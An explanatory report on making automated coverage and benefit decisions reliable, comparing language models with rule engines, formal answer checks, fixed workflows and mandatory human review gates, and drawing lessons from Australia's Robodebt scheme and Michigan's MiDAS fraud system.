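Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 models, including newer ones. The models wrote only the facts, and the engine applied SARA's human-encoded rules. On tax amounts, the engine raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83%. So the engine mostly helped models that were bad at the calculation, which the best models no longer were by late 2025.

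All 12 models did better without the engine on SARA's yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 95% answering directly and 87% with the engine. The gap was largest on conceptual questions, such as whether a child counts as a dependent. These questions involve little arithmetic for an engine to get right, but the model still has to fit every fact into the engine's vocabulary.

The direct scores may be inflated, though, because SARA has been public since 2020 and models may have been trained on it. To test this, the researchers showed each model an original SARA passage among slightly reworded copies and asked it to pick the original. After correcting for guessing and for models' tendency to pick certain positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

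The researchers therefore built SARA+, a set of altered versions. They changed numbers in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the rules, or did both. They also reworded the conceptual questions without changing any answers. These are the average scores of the 12 models, with both kinds of numerical change in the first two rows:

| Questions | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Engine, original | Engine, altered |
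|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes or no, with calculation | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes or no, conceptual | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

The engine's results held up better when the numbers changed, as expected, because Prolog applies unfamiliar thresholds the same way as familiar ones. This is an advantage for organisations whose rules change every year, but it isn't universal. With the engine, o4-mini still fell from 85% to 70% on tax amounts, nearly the same drop as when it answered directly. Part of the fall in the second row may also come from arithmetic errors rather than memorisation. The false claims in the altered cases differ from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, so a model that uses the right method but makes an arithmetic error will often misjudge them.

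### The head start from human-encoded rules

In these tests, a model that answers directly has to interpret both the rules and the case, while a model that works with human-encoded rules only has to interpret the case. Without the encoded rules, GPT-5 got 53 of Jurayj and colleagues' cases right with the engine, compared with 86 when it had the encoded rules and the worked examples.

The worked examples may help more here than they would in practice. Holzenberger and colleagues made the tax-amount cases by combining pairs of their other cases, so a new case may closely resemble one the model has just seen solved.

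The answer key also gives the engine an advantage. Kordjamshidi and colleagues calculated the new answers in SARA+ by running the altered facts through the same Prolog rules the engine uses in the test. If one of those rules misstates the statute, the engine would repeat the mistake and be marked correct, while a model that applied the statute correctly would be marked wrong. SARA's rules are short and the researchers checked them carefully, so there may be few such mistakes. An insurer encoding a 20-page policy can't assume that, so it would need an answer key that people had worked out from the policy's text.

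Contracts lack these advantages. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. The models translated both texts into logic, and a solver decided. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate this way than when it answered directly (75% against 63%). DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 68% to 45%, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer. All five models were more accurate when they decided from the logic themselves than when the solver did. The researchers found that in those cases the models often relied on assumptions that weren't in the logic instead of working through it.

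The solver lost accuracy mainly because it was strict. If a translation leaves out an assumption that any lawyer would make, the solver returns "doesn't follow". Missing support that exists can be a better error than finding support that doesn't, and the solver made the second error less common. Claude wrongly found support for a statement in 20% of cases when it answered directly but in only 4% with the solver, and the rate fell for the other four models too. An insurer that sent every "doesn't follow" to a nurse would refer too many cases but approve few by mistake. If it treated "doesn't follow" as a refusal, the same strictness would hurt patients by wrongly denying them coverage.

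### Contradictory files

In September 2026, Sadowski and Chudziak published some of the most recent tests on SARA. Without a rule engine, GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the right tax on 97% of ordinary cases, and three other reasoning models did so on about 90%. The models were much less reliable when the file contradicted itself. The researchers added a sentence to Alice's case saying that she and Bob file jointly, but kept the one saying that they file separately. GPT-5 mini again answered $6,621. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four models gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time, although they could have declined to answer.

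The researchers didn't test a rule engine, but one probably wouldn't solve this. The Prolog format above represents a joint return as a fact and separate returns as the absence of that fact. The model would either record the joint return or leave it out, so the engine would receive a case without the contradiction.

A simple remedy worked fairly well. When asked only whether the facts were consistent, without calculating anything, the same models detected 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Referring the cases they flagged lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. An insurer could run the same check on a patient's file before translating it.

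None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably calculate better than GPT-5.1, which would leave the engine little to add on arithmetic. They may also translate better, and most of the engine's remaining errors come from translation. So it is hard to say which approach would gain more from the stronger models.

### Checking an answer against formal rules

A rule engine can also check a decision that a model has already written. Amazon Web Services sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first turns a written policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations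 agree, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

The researchers' example is a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Anyone can pay for part of the ticket with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A 70-year-old with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The chatbot is wrong, because using $15 of credits lowers the cost from $35.75 to about $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

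For the back-pain patient, a letter might say that eight weeks of home exercise meets the criterion. The solver would report that this could be true or false depending on whether the file includes an exercise plan, and an insurer could then request the plan.

AWS's 2025 announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. An, Bayless and colleagues' paper also reports more than 99%, but for what they call soundness, which is $1-r$, where $r$ is the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly approves an answer. A checker that never approved anything would therefore score 100% for soundness.

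On one benchmark of 1,689 decisions, the service wrongly approved 10, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. It approved only 179 answers in total. The same paper compares it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a judge, without any formal logic:

| Checker | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of correct answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
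| Formal check, one translation | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% | 67.0% |

A customer who sees an approval mostly wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is about 1 in 18 for the formal check and 1 in 14 for Claude. The formal check is safer, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in soundness, and it approves only about a quarter as many correct answers as Claude does. If an insurer sent out approved letters automatically and had staff read the rest, about 11% of letters would go out without staff reading them. The formal check may do better on a policy that experts have corrected line by line, and its objections can help a chatbot improve a rejected answer.

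The weak points lie outside the logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. A student's statement that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also reports problems without blocking anything, so the customer's software has to act on them. Even if that software blocks every letter without a "valid" result, a forbidden letter can still go out if the models all mistranslate it the same way.

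### Choosing between translations

Agreement between translations is useful evidence but doesn't prove that they are correct. Some newer methods try to provide stronger evidence. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to a reading that a separate linguistic analysis derives from the sentence, and it can abstain when the check is inconclusive. It can still certify a wrong translation if that analysis misreads the sentence.

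Acar and Goldweber (2026) observe in *Safe Autoformalization* that an imperfect translation can still be safe if it errs in the right direction. Suppose an insurer wants to encode "lack of meaningful improvement", and a model proposes three versions: the patient's pain score fell by less than 10%, by less than 30% or by less than 50%. A solver can order these by strictness, since anyone who meets the strictest version also meets the others. Acar and Goldweber then ask a language model narrow questions about the gaps between neighbouring versions, such as whether a patient who improved by 10% to 30% still lacks meaningful improvement. The method uses the answers to find the loosest version that is still safe for approvals, searching from the strict end, and the strictest version that every qualifying patient must meet, searching from the loose end.

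If the first search stops at 10% and the second at 50%, software can treat a patient who improved by 5% as meeting this criterion and one who improved by 60% as failing it. Cases in between go to a nurse. Referrals then depend on disagreement about what the policy means rather than on the model's confidence, which was a poor guide in earlier tests.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 20 security rules that experts had judged, and it never chose an unsafe translation. Taking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases. Asking the same model about each translation as a whole, rather than about the gaps, was also unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. With only 20 rules tested, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the researchers found at least three unsafe choices in a further 152 rules. The proof of safety assumes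 that the language model never wrongly accepts a gap, but it evidently did so in those three cases.

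## Fixing the steps of the process in advance

A rule engine can determine whether a scan request meets the written criteria, but the insurer also has to find the right policy, read the file, ask for missing documents, involve a nurse where necessary and send a letter. An agent uses a model to choose the next step, while a workflow uses code. A workflow can guarantee that a nurse approves every refusal before it goes out, but instructions to an agent can't. There is less evidence that a workflow makes the decisions themselves more accurate.

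### The range from agents to workflows

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the case and chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. For the back-pain patient, an agent might open the policy, notice that it requires an exercise plan, search the patient's older records for one and write to the clinic. It can do this without anyone having foreseen those steps, but its designers can't rule out that it will skip them and refuse.

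In a workflow, programmers set the order of the steps, the branches and the approvals before the first case arrives. For example, code might look up the policy, have a model fill in a form from the clinical note, run the rules and send every refusal to a nurse. The model can still misread the note, but it can't skip the nurse's review.

Many systems fall between these extremes. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes three levels, with rough figures for each:

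| Level | How it runs | Determinism | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | Agents reason within a limited scope, with fixed checkpoints and human approvals | About 50% | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Hybrid | The steps are fixed, and some of them call a model to interpret or classify something | About 90% | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Deterministic | Code does everything | 100% | None |

A process can move down this table over time. An agent works out how to do a new task, and once the procedure has proved reliable, software extracts it from the agent's records and saves it as a fixed workflow.

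In the hybrid row, it matters what a model's output can affect. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into three types: code executes the step, a model picks from a declared list of answers, or a model writes freely. The format doesn't let free text choose the next step. A model can write a paragraph about the patient's exercises, but only a listed answer such as "plan missing" can send the case down a different branch.

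*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) argues for agents because they can revise their plans when people correct themselves partway through a request. Specialists who can't program can also read and change an agent's instructions, which are in plain language. At an insurer, for example, a nurse could edit an agent's procedure directly but would need a programmer to change a workflow.

### Compiled AI

Trooskens and colleagues use a model to write the workflow and then mostly keep the model out of the running system. Their method, compiled AI, has five steps.

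1. Someone writes a specification that lists the inputs, the steps and the rules.
2. Software selects templates that people have already tested, for jobs such as reading a database or retrying a failed request.
3. A model writes the short functions that are specific to this process, usually 20 to 50 lines each.
4. Software runs four checks. It scans the code for security flaws, checks its syntax and data types, runs it on test cases in isolation, and compares its outputs with known correct answers. If a check fails, the model gets the errors and tries again.
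5. The finished code handles every case. It calls a model only for narrow tasks such as reading a clinical note, and the code determines when that happens and which fields the model must return.

Their worked example is an insurer's review of requests for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and extracts four facts: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar measure called A1C, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Code then approves the request if the patient has diabetes, or if the BMI is at least 30 and earlier treatments failed. Otherwise it refuses the request.

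The example also shows why a person should read the generated code. The specification requires the BMI to be between 10 and 100, but the printed program doesn't check this. It checks that the A1C is between 3 and 20, although the coverage rule never uses the A1C. If the model read a BMI of 27.5 as 275, the program would approve a patient who doesn't qualify. The listing may be abridged, but a real program could easily contain the same kind of mismatch.

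In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) had six models write workflows for 29 IT tasks at IBM. Splitting the writing into stages raised the share of well-formed workflows from 31.5–82.8%, depending on the model, to 74.1–97.8%. They warn that a well-formed workflow can still choose the wrong action, which checks on its form wouldn't find. Of the four checks in compiled AI, the comparison with known answers is the main protection against wrong actions, but it only covers the situations someone put in the test cases.

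### What the compiled AI experiments measured

Trooskens and colleagues first tested their method on 400 function-calling tasks, which require choosing the right software function for a plain-language request and filling in its inputs. It completed 384 of them (96%). The accuracy check caught the other 16 before anyone could use the faulty code. The programs that passed then worked every time, but they had already matched the known answers, so this is better evidence of repeatability than of accuracy on new requests. The same model gave reproducible results 95% of the time when it handled each request directly.

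A compiled program costs something to build and little or nothing to run. If building it costs $C$, each run with a model in charge costs $a$, and each run of the program costs $r$, the program pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{a-r}$$

runs. Building a program took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, while a direct request took 552. The program therefore recovers its cost after about 17 runs, and after 1,000 runs it has used 57 times fewer tokens.

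These savings matter less for high-stakes decisions than they sound. At the paper's prices, a million direct requests cost $21,500 in model fees, or about 2 cents each. If a referral costs $40 in nurse time, as in the earlier example, one extra referral cancels the savings on nearly 1,900 requests. A scan request involves much more text than a function call, but even at twenty times the price, the model fee would be under 50 cents per request. An insurer choosing between these designs should give errors and referrals much more weight than model fees.

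The other experiment used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and inconsistent layouts. A program that searched for text patterns without a model got 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, right. Compiled code that called a model for each reading task got 80.0%, the same as using the model directly. It did better on the invoice lines, at 80.4% compared with 74.5%. So fixing the steps didn't help the model read the key fields, and one in five was still wrong. The savings in the function-calling test also don't apply here, because this version calls a model for every invoice.

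Neither experiment involved a decision that had to be justified. Nobody has a right to reasons for an invoice number or grounds to contest a correctly chosen function. The results show that fixed code can be cheap and repeatable and can match a model that works alone, but not that its refusals would be correct or well explained.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a similar test on three everyday phone tasks, such as moving an alarm and disabling the rest. They had a model write each workflow from records of an agent's successful runs. The workflows completed all 30 new cases, compared with 29 for the agent, and reduced the median cost per run by a factor of 98. The workflows recovered their cost, including that of the agent's recorded runs, after 31 to 50 uses.

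They also tried building each workflow from a single recorded run. The alarm workflow then succeeded in only 4 of 10 new cases and the song-deletion workflow in 2 of 10, because the model had treated details of one request as part of the general procedure. Three recorded runs were enough to fix both. However, every type of request in the test had also appeared in the full set of recordings. An insurer that compiled a workflow from last year's files could not be sure that next year's would contain only the same types of request.

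### Fixed workflows against free agents

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei et al., 2026) compared the two designs on 19 tasks. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, spent about six weeks building a fixed workflow for each task. They then gave an agent the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and let it choose its own steps. The table shows some of the scores, most of which measure accuracy.

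| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rules | 50% | 15% |
| Questions about financial data | 75% | 32% |
| Tasks in medical records | 87% | 69% |
| Airline rules | 98% | 89% |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% |
| Reasoning about dates | 84% | 93% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% |
| Cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflows won on 12 tasks and the agents on 7. The workflows' largest leads were on financial questions and tax, where the right procedure is much the same for every case. The agents never won by more than 9 points.

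The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, though, because people tuned the workflows by hand while the agents used a default prompt. Hand-tuning also raised the average score of prompts that asked the model for an answer in one step, without tools, from 47% to 56%. That gain is about as large as the workflows' 8-point lead over the agents, so tuned agents might have caught up on average. Tuning alone seems unlikely to close a 35-point gap on tax. But many of the agents' failures came from malformed tool calls, which stronger models may make less often, and in the harness experiments described earlier, extra structure often held strong coding agents back.

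Another advantage of a workflow is that when it is wrong, its developers can find the step that failed. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-stage workflow that assigns customs codes to products. These codes determine import duties, and the workflow has to cite the rules behind each one, so the task is closer to making a justified decision than reading invoices is. Its first choice matched the benchmark's answer for 64.2% of 632 products at the six-digit level and for 75.0% at the broader four-digit level.

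The researchers traced each of the 158 four-digit errors to a stage. In 102 cases, the right heading was still on the list at the fourth stage, where a model compared the candidates against the detailed rules and ranked another one first. An engineer would know from this to improve that ranking first. In 35 cases, the initial search never found the right heading, and the later stages couldn't add it because they only narrowed the list. An agent might have noticed that the candidates fitted badly and searched again.

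Some of the workflow's apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. With help from another model, an expert reviewed the 226 cases where the two disagreed at the six-digit level and judged that the rules supported the workflow's answer better in 96 of them. Counting those as correct would raise the workflow's accuracy from 64.2% to about 79%. The researchers call this audit preliminary, and because it covered only disagreements, it couldn't find cases where the workflow and the benchmark made the same mistake.

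### Mandatory review gates

A step in a workflow can also be a person's approval. At a mandatory review gate, software saves the case and stops, and the decision can't take effect until an authorised person approves it. This is a stronger safeguard than letting staff override decisions, because an override requires someone to notice the mistake. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows on n8n, a platform for building automations with little or no code, and found that human approval gates and planned fallback paths were relatively uncommon. Most of these workflows do things like drafting text, though, so the finding may be weak evidence of how insurers work.

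Seck's design, which logs each reasoning step as it runs, also includes review gates. The system, called Cognitive Core, has nine types of step, each of which has to return certain fields. One type challenges the proposed decision, another reconsiders it after the challenge, and another assigns the case to a review tier:

- **Auto:** the decision takes effect immediately.
- **Spot check:** the decision takes effect, and people review a 10% sample.
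- **Gate:** the decision waits for a reviewer's approval.
- **Hold:** the case stops at the highest tier.

Software enforces the tier, and later steps can't lower it. But a model largely chooses the tier, using the record of the earlier steps. In Seck's test, the system upheld an insurer's refusal and assigned it to "spot check", so the refusal would have had only a one-in-ten chance of review. The decision was right, but the design doesn't guarantee that a person sees every refusal. An insurer that wants this guarantee should code it as a fixed rule.

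The insurer also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. In Seck's design, a review can end in approval, rejection or a timeout, and the case then either resumes or terminates. If the system issued a refusal after a timeout, refusals could go out without the mandatory review when the queue was longest.

### Eleven insurance appeals

Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against refusals of prior authorization. For each appeal, a system could overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective. Two simpler systems received the same documents. One answered in a single model call, and the other used one call to write a plan and another to carry it out. Neither was an agent as this report uses the term, although Seck names the single-call system after ReAct, an agent loop.

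Seck reports that Cognitive Core got 91% of the appeals right, compared with 55% and 45% for the simpler systems. The paper's own case-by-case results give one fewer correct answer for each system:

| System | Reported score | Correct in the case results | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 48% to 98% |
| Single call | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 17% to 77% |
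| Plan, then answer | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 11% to 69% |

The intervals, calculated here from the case results with the exact binomial method, overlap a great deal. Comparing the systems case by case is a fairer test because they all handled the same appeals. Cognitive Core was right and the single call wrong on four appeals, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same system one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but isn't good evidence that Cognitive Core is better.

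The paper's main claim is that Cognitive Core made no silent errors, while the simpler systems made five and six (six and seven in the case results). Both of Cognitive Core's wrong decisions did go to a reviewer. But so did five of its correct ones, which makes seven referrals out of 11. If the system had picked seven appeals at random, it would have caught both errors with a probability of

$$\frac{7}{11} \times \frac{6}{10} \approx 38\%.$$

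It decided only four appeals without mandatory review, and getting all four right is compatible with an error rate as high as 53%. The simpler systems had no way to refer a case, so all their errors counted as silent. A better comparison would have let them refer seven appeals too.

The test has two other limits as evidence about workflows. Seck chose the appeals to expose weaknesses that the system was meant to fix. Cognitive Core can run a fixed sequence, but in this test a model chose most of the steps and software forced a few, such as a challenge after each drafted decision. The test is therefore evidence about required checks and reviews more than about fixed sequences.

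One of the appeals shows why such checks might help. The patient had tried only one drug, and not for long enough, so the refusal was correct. The two-call system identified in its plan that the patient didn't meet the criteria, but its second call overturned the refusal anyway. Nothing in that system made the decision depend on the finding. In a workflow, code could have prevented the system from overturning a refusal when an unmet criterion was on record and no exception applied.

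### Separating the decision from its wording

A workflow can also let code decide and leave only the wording to a model. The maths tutor in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) works this way. Rules choose the tutor's next action, based on the student's answers and an estimate of what the student has mastered. For example, a student has to attempt a problem before getting a hint. The model, GPT-4o-mini, then turns the chosen action into a friendly message.

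Kadir used 2,400 simulated runs to compare this rule-based tutor with the same model working from a single prompt. The rule-based tutor followed the teaching rules 100% of the time, and the single-prompt tutor 62.4%. Six education experts compared 24 pairs of conversations and preferred the rule-based tutor in 91.7% of their judgements.

However, the simulated students' estimated mastery rose by 0.70 with the single-prompt tutor and by 0.40 with the rule-based tutor. The single-prompt tutor gave an average of 6.8 hints per conversation, compared with 0.44 for the rule-based tutor. Kadir argues that so many hints inflate performance without real learning, which is plausible, but an experiment with simulated students can't determine whether it is true. The result shows that a system can follow its rules perfectly without doing better on the outcome those rules are meant to improve.

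The 100% also applies to the tutor's choice of action, not to every word it says. The model is prompted not to change the decisions, but this only reduces the risk, so its message could still give away an answer. An insurer that used a model to write its letters would have the same problem unless it used templates, which would make the letters stiffer.

### Cases that fit no branch

Code has to do something with every case, including those its programmers didn't anticipate. In the GLP-1 example, the program refuses any request that doesn't match one of its two approval rules. If the chart summary leaves out a patient's diabetes, or the model misses it, the patient may get the same refusal as someone without the disease. The only reason the program records is "Does not meet criteria", which gives the patient nothing specific to contest.

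Designers can easily change a system that refuses by default. They can give each fact one of three values (yes, no or unknown) and have the code propose a refusal only when it can identify a requirement that a known fact fails. Everything else goes to a nurse. For the back-pain patient, an unknown exercise plan would then lead to a request for the plan rather than a refusal.

Missing branches can be hard to spot because the output may look normal. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarises logs from industrial shifts for the next crew. When a single prompt produced the whole summary, no summary had all the required sections filled in. The developers then built a workflow in which code copied facts such as times and severity levels from the log, and the model only made judgements. If the model returned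 a different value for a copied fact, the software kept the original and recorded the discrepancy.

In a test of 15 synthetic logs, this raised the share of complete summaries to only 47%. Every incomplete summary was for a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The developers hadn't written a branch for that case, so the workflow left sections blank, and a reader couldn't tell a quiet shift from a software fault. Once they changed the code to list what it had examined and report that it had found nothing, all the summaries were complete.

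García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest sending requests to a compiled workflow when one fits and to an agent when none does, though they haven't tested this. For coverage decisions, a nurse could take the agent's place. Either approach depends on detecting when no workflow fits, and the small decision model described earlier missed three-quarters of the cases in which "none of these" was the right answer.

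Some cases also appear to fit a branch when they don't. *Metadata-Driven AI* describes stored programs that first check whether a new file has the columns they need. This check catches a renamed column, but not a change of units in a cost column from dollars to thousands of dollars. Similarly, if a clinic started recording treatment length in days, a compiled scan workflow could read 28 days as 28 weeks and approve the request.

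## How constrained systems fail

A workflow that read days as weeks would make the same mistake for every patient from that clinic. Governments in Australia and the US state of Michigan have made mistakes of this kind on a far larger scale. Both applied fixed rules to structured records, without a generative model, and anyone who knew the rules could have worked out whom they would harm.

### Robodebt

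Australia pays income support each fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that used annual tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. Software divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who couldn't show that their reports were right got a demand for repayment.

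Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the student's A$13,000 comes to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,600, although the student owes nothing.

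Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage but fails for casual workers. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it also fails for students, because the tax year and academic year don't coincide.

The department had previously investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies a year, and it could demand records from employers. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times as many. It saved effort by no longer asking employers for records, so people had to find payslips that were sometimes six years old. A casual security guard couldn't get his because his employer had closed. His debt of A$3,777.43 fell to zero after he supplied more details of his earnings.

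The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An average was not a legal basis for claiming this money, although some of these people did owe money and a few owed at least as much as they had paid.

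Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during its preparation, and that another misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. Glenn, then the acting Ombudsman, concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He also reported that the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high. A tribunal that heard individual appeals rejected averaging repeatedly, but the department kept using it.

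Complaints and press coverage exposed the problem in late 2016, but the scheme ended only three years later, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. A class action began in November 2019, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later published thousands of documents about what officials had known. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. But AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's cost at about A$565 million, and the 2026 settlement adds as much as A$548.5 million, including compensation for people who became mentally ill after a death that one of these debts contributed to.

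A more flexible system would not necessarily have done better. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government considered using AI and ruled it out. In the scheme's first year, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, so the mistake began before the software was used. A language model told to average the income would have done so too. If asked instead whether a casual worker had been overpaid, it might have replied that an annual total isn't enough to tell.

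### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to determine whether the person had committed fraud, and began collecting money from wages and tax refunds.

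Two rules caused most of the harm. One spread a person's income evenly over time, as Robodebt did. The other presumed that people who didn't respond were guilty. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of an appeals court opinion, explains that the multiple-choice questionnaires didn't tell people why the software had flagged them. Failing to respond, or giving any affirmative answer, led to an automatic finding of fraud that no person reviewed. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute.

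The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making these fraud findings automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The scale of the errors became public after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for an inquiry. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that a first review covered 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the final review covered 40,195 cases decided by the computer and that the agency reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000 false findings of fraud.

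The final review also shows how the errors went unnoticed for so long. It covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, including some in which staff had been involved. Nearly 70% of the findings were wrong, and an agency that relied on appeals to reveal its mistakes would have missed all of these errors.

Errors were less common when staff were involved, but still frequent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of reviewed cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged wage data. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 47.5% doesn't measure the value of human review. But the 72% figure suggests that staff who work from the same faulty averages will make many of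 the same mistakes.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. A further $20 million settlement, for about 3,000 people, came only in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Both systems turned missing information into a finding against the person. Some Australians never saw the first letter because the department had sent it to an old address. A rule that sent every unanswered letter to an investigator would have been just as fixed and much safer, but it would have removed most of the savings.

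### Rules that misstate the law

A coding error can produce a wrong rule. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found one in Michigan's fraud software, this time in people's favour. The agency had programmed the penalties incorrectly, setting them too low at least 49.4% of the time, and may have missed $840 million as a result.

Robodebt's code had no such error and did what the department had designed it to do. Testing the software against its specification would catch Michigan's penalty error, but Robodebt would pass. Someone has to compare the rules with the statute to find an unlawful design. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Supporters of rule engines can fairly reply that their systems at least allow this comparison. A lawyer can read "divide annual income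 by 26" and object, but could learn nothing about a language model's legal errors from reading its weights.

Other laws can't be encoded exactly. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have an "open texture", meaning they have clear cases but also borderline ones that no definition settles in advance. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car. Whether it covers a toy car or roller skates depends on the rule's purpose, and its drafters may never have considered the question. "Medically necessary" and the scan policy's "lack of meaningful improvement" are both open-textured terms.

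An engineer who needs a yes or a no has to replace an open term, such as "lack of meaningful improvement", with a precise one. If the code defines it as a fall of less than 30% in the pain score, it will refuse a patient whose pain fell by 31% but who still can't climb stairs. MiDAS made a much cruder substitution. The penalties were for intentional misrepresentation, which depends on what a person knew and meant, but the software inferred it from an unanswered questionnaire. UNSW Allens Hub (2023) argued in a submission to the royal commission that automation suits prescriptive rules, while most government decisions require some discretion.

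The argument for the sharp rule is that it treats everyone alike and anyone can dispute it. A nurse or a language model, by contrast, may draw the line at 20% for one patient and 40% for the next without recording either figure. Hart accepted that legal systems need both certainty and room for later judgement. The argument is convincing if the code refers borderline patients to a person, but much less so if it refuses them.

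### Missing fields and false facts

A correct rule still fails if the system has nowhere to record a fact that matters. One woman in Glenn's report had worked casually for three employers. She had her payslips and a diary of her hours, but the online questions seemed to ask only for her employers' names and an annual total. The department replied that the system would have accepted a breakdown by fortnight, which she hadn't realised. It calculated a debt of A$2,203.24, which a specialist reduced to A$332.21 after reading the payslips. A missing field does the same harm as a missing answer on a fixed list. Designers can also repair it for everyone at once, if complaints reach them.

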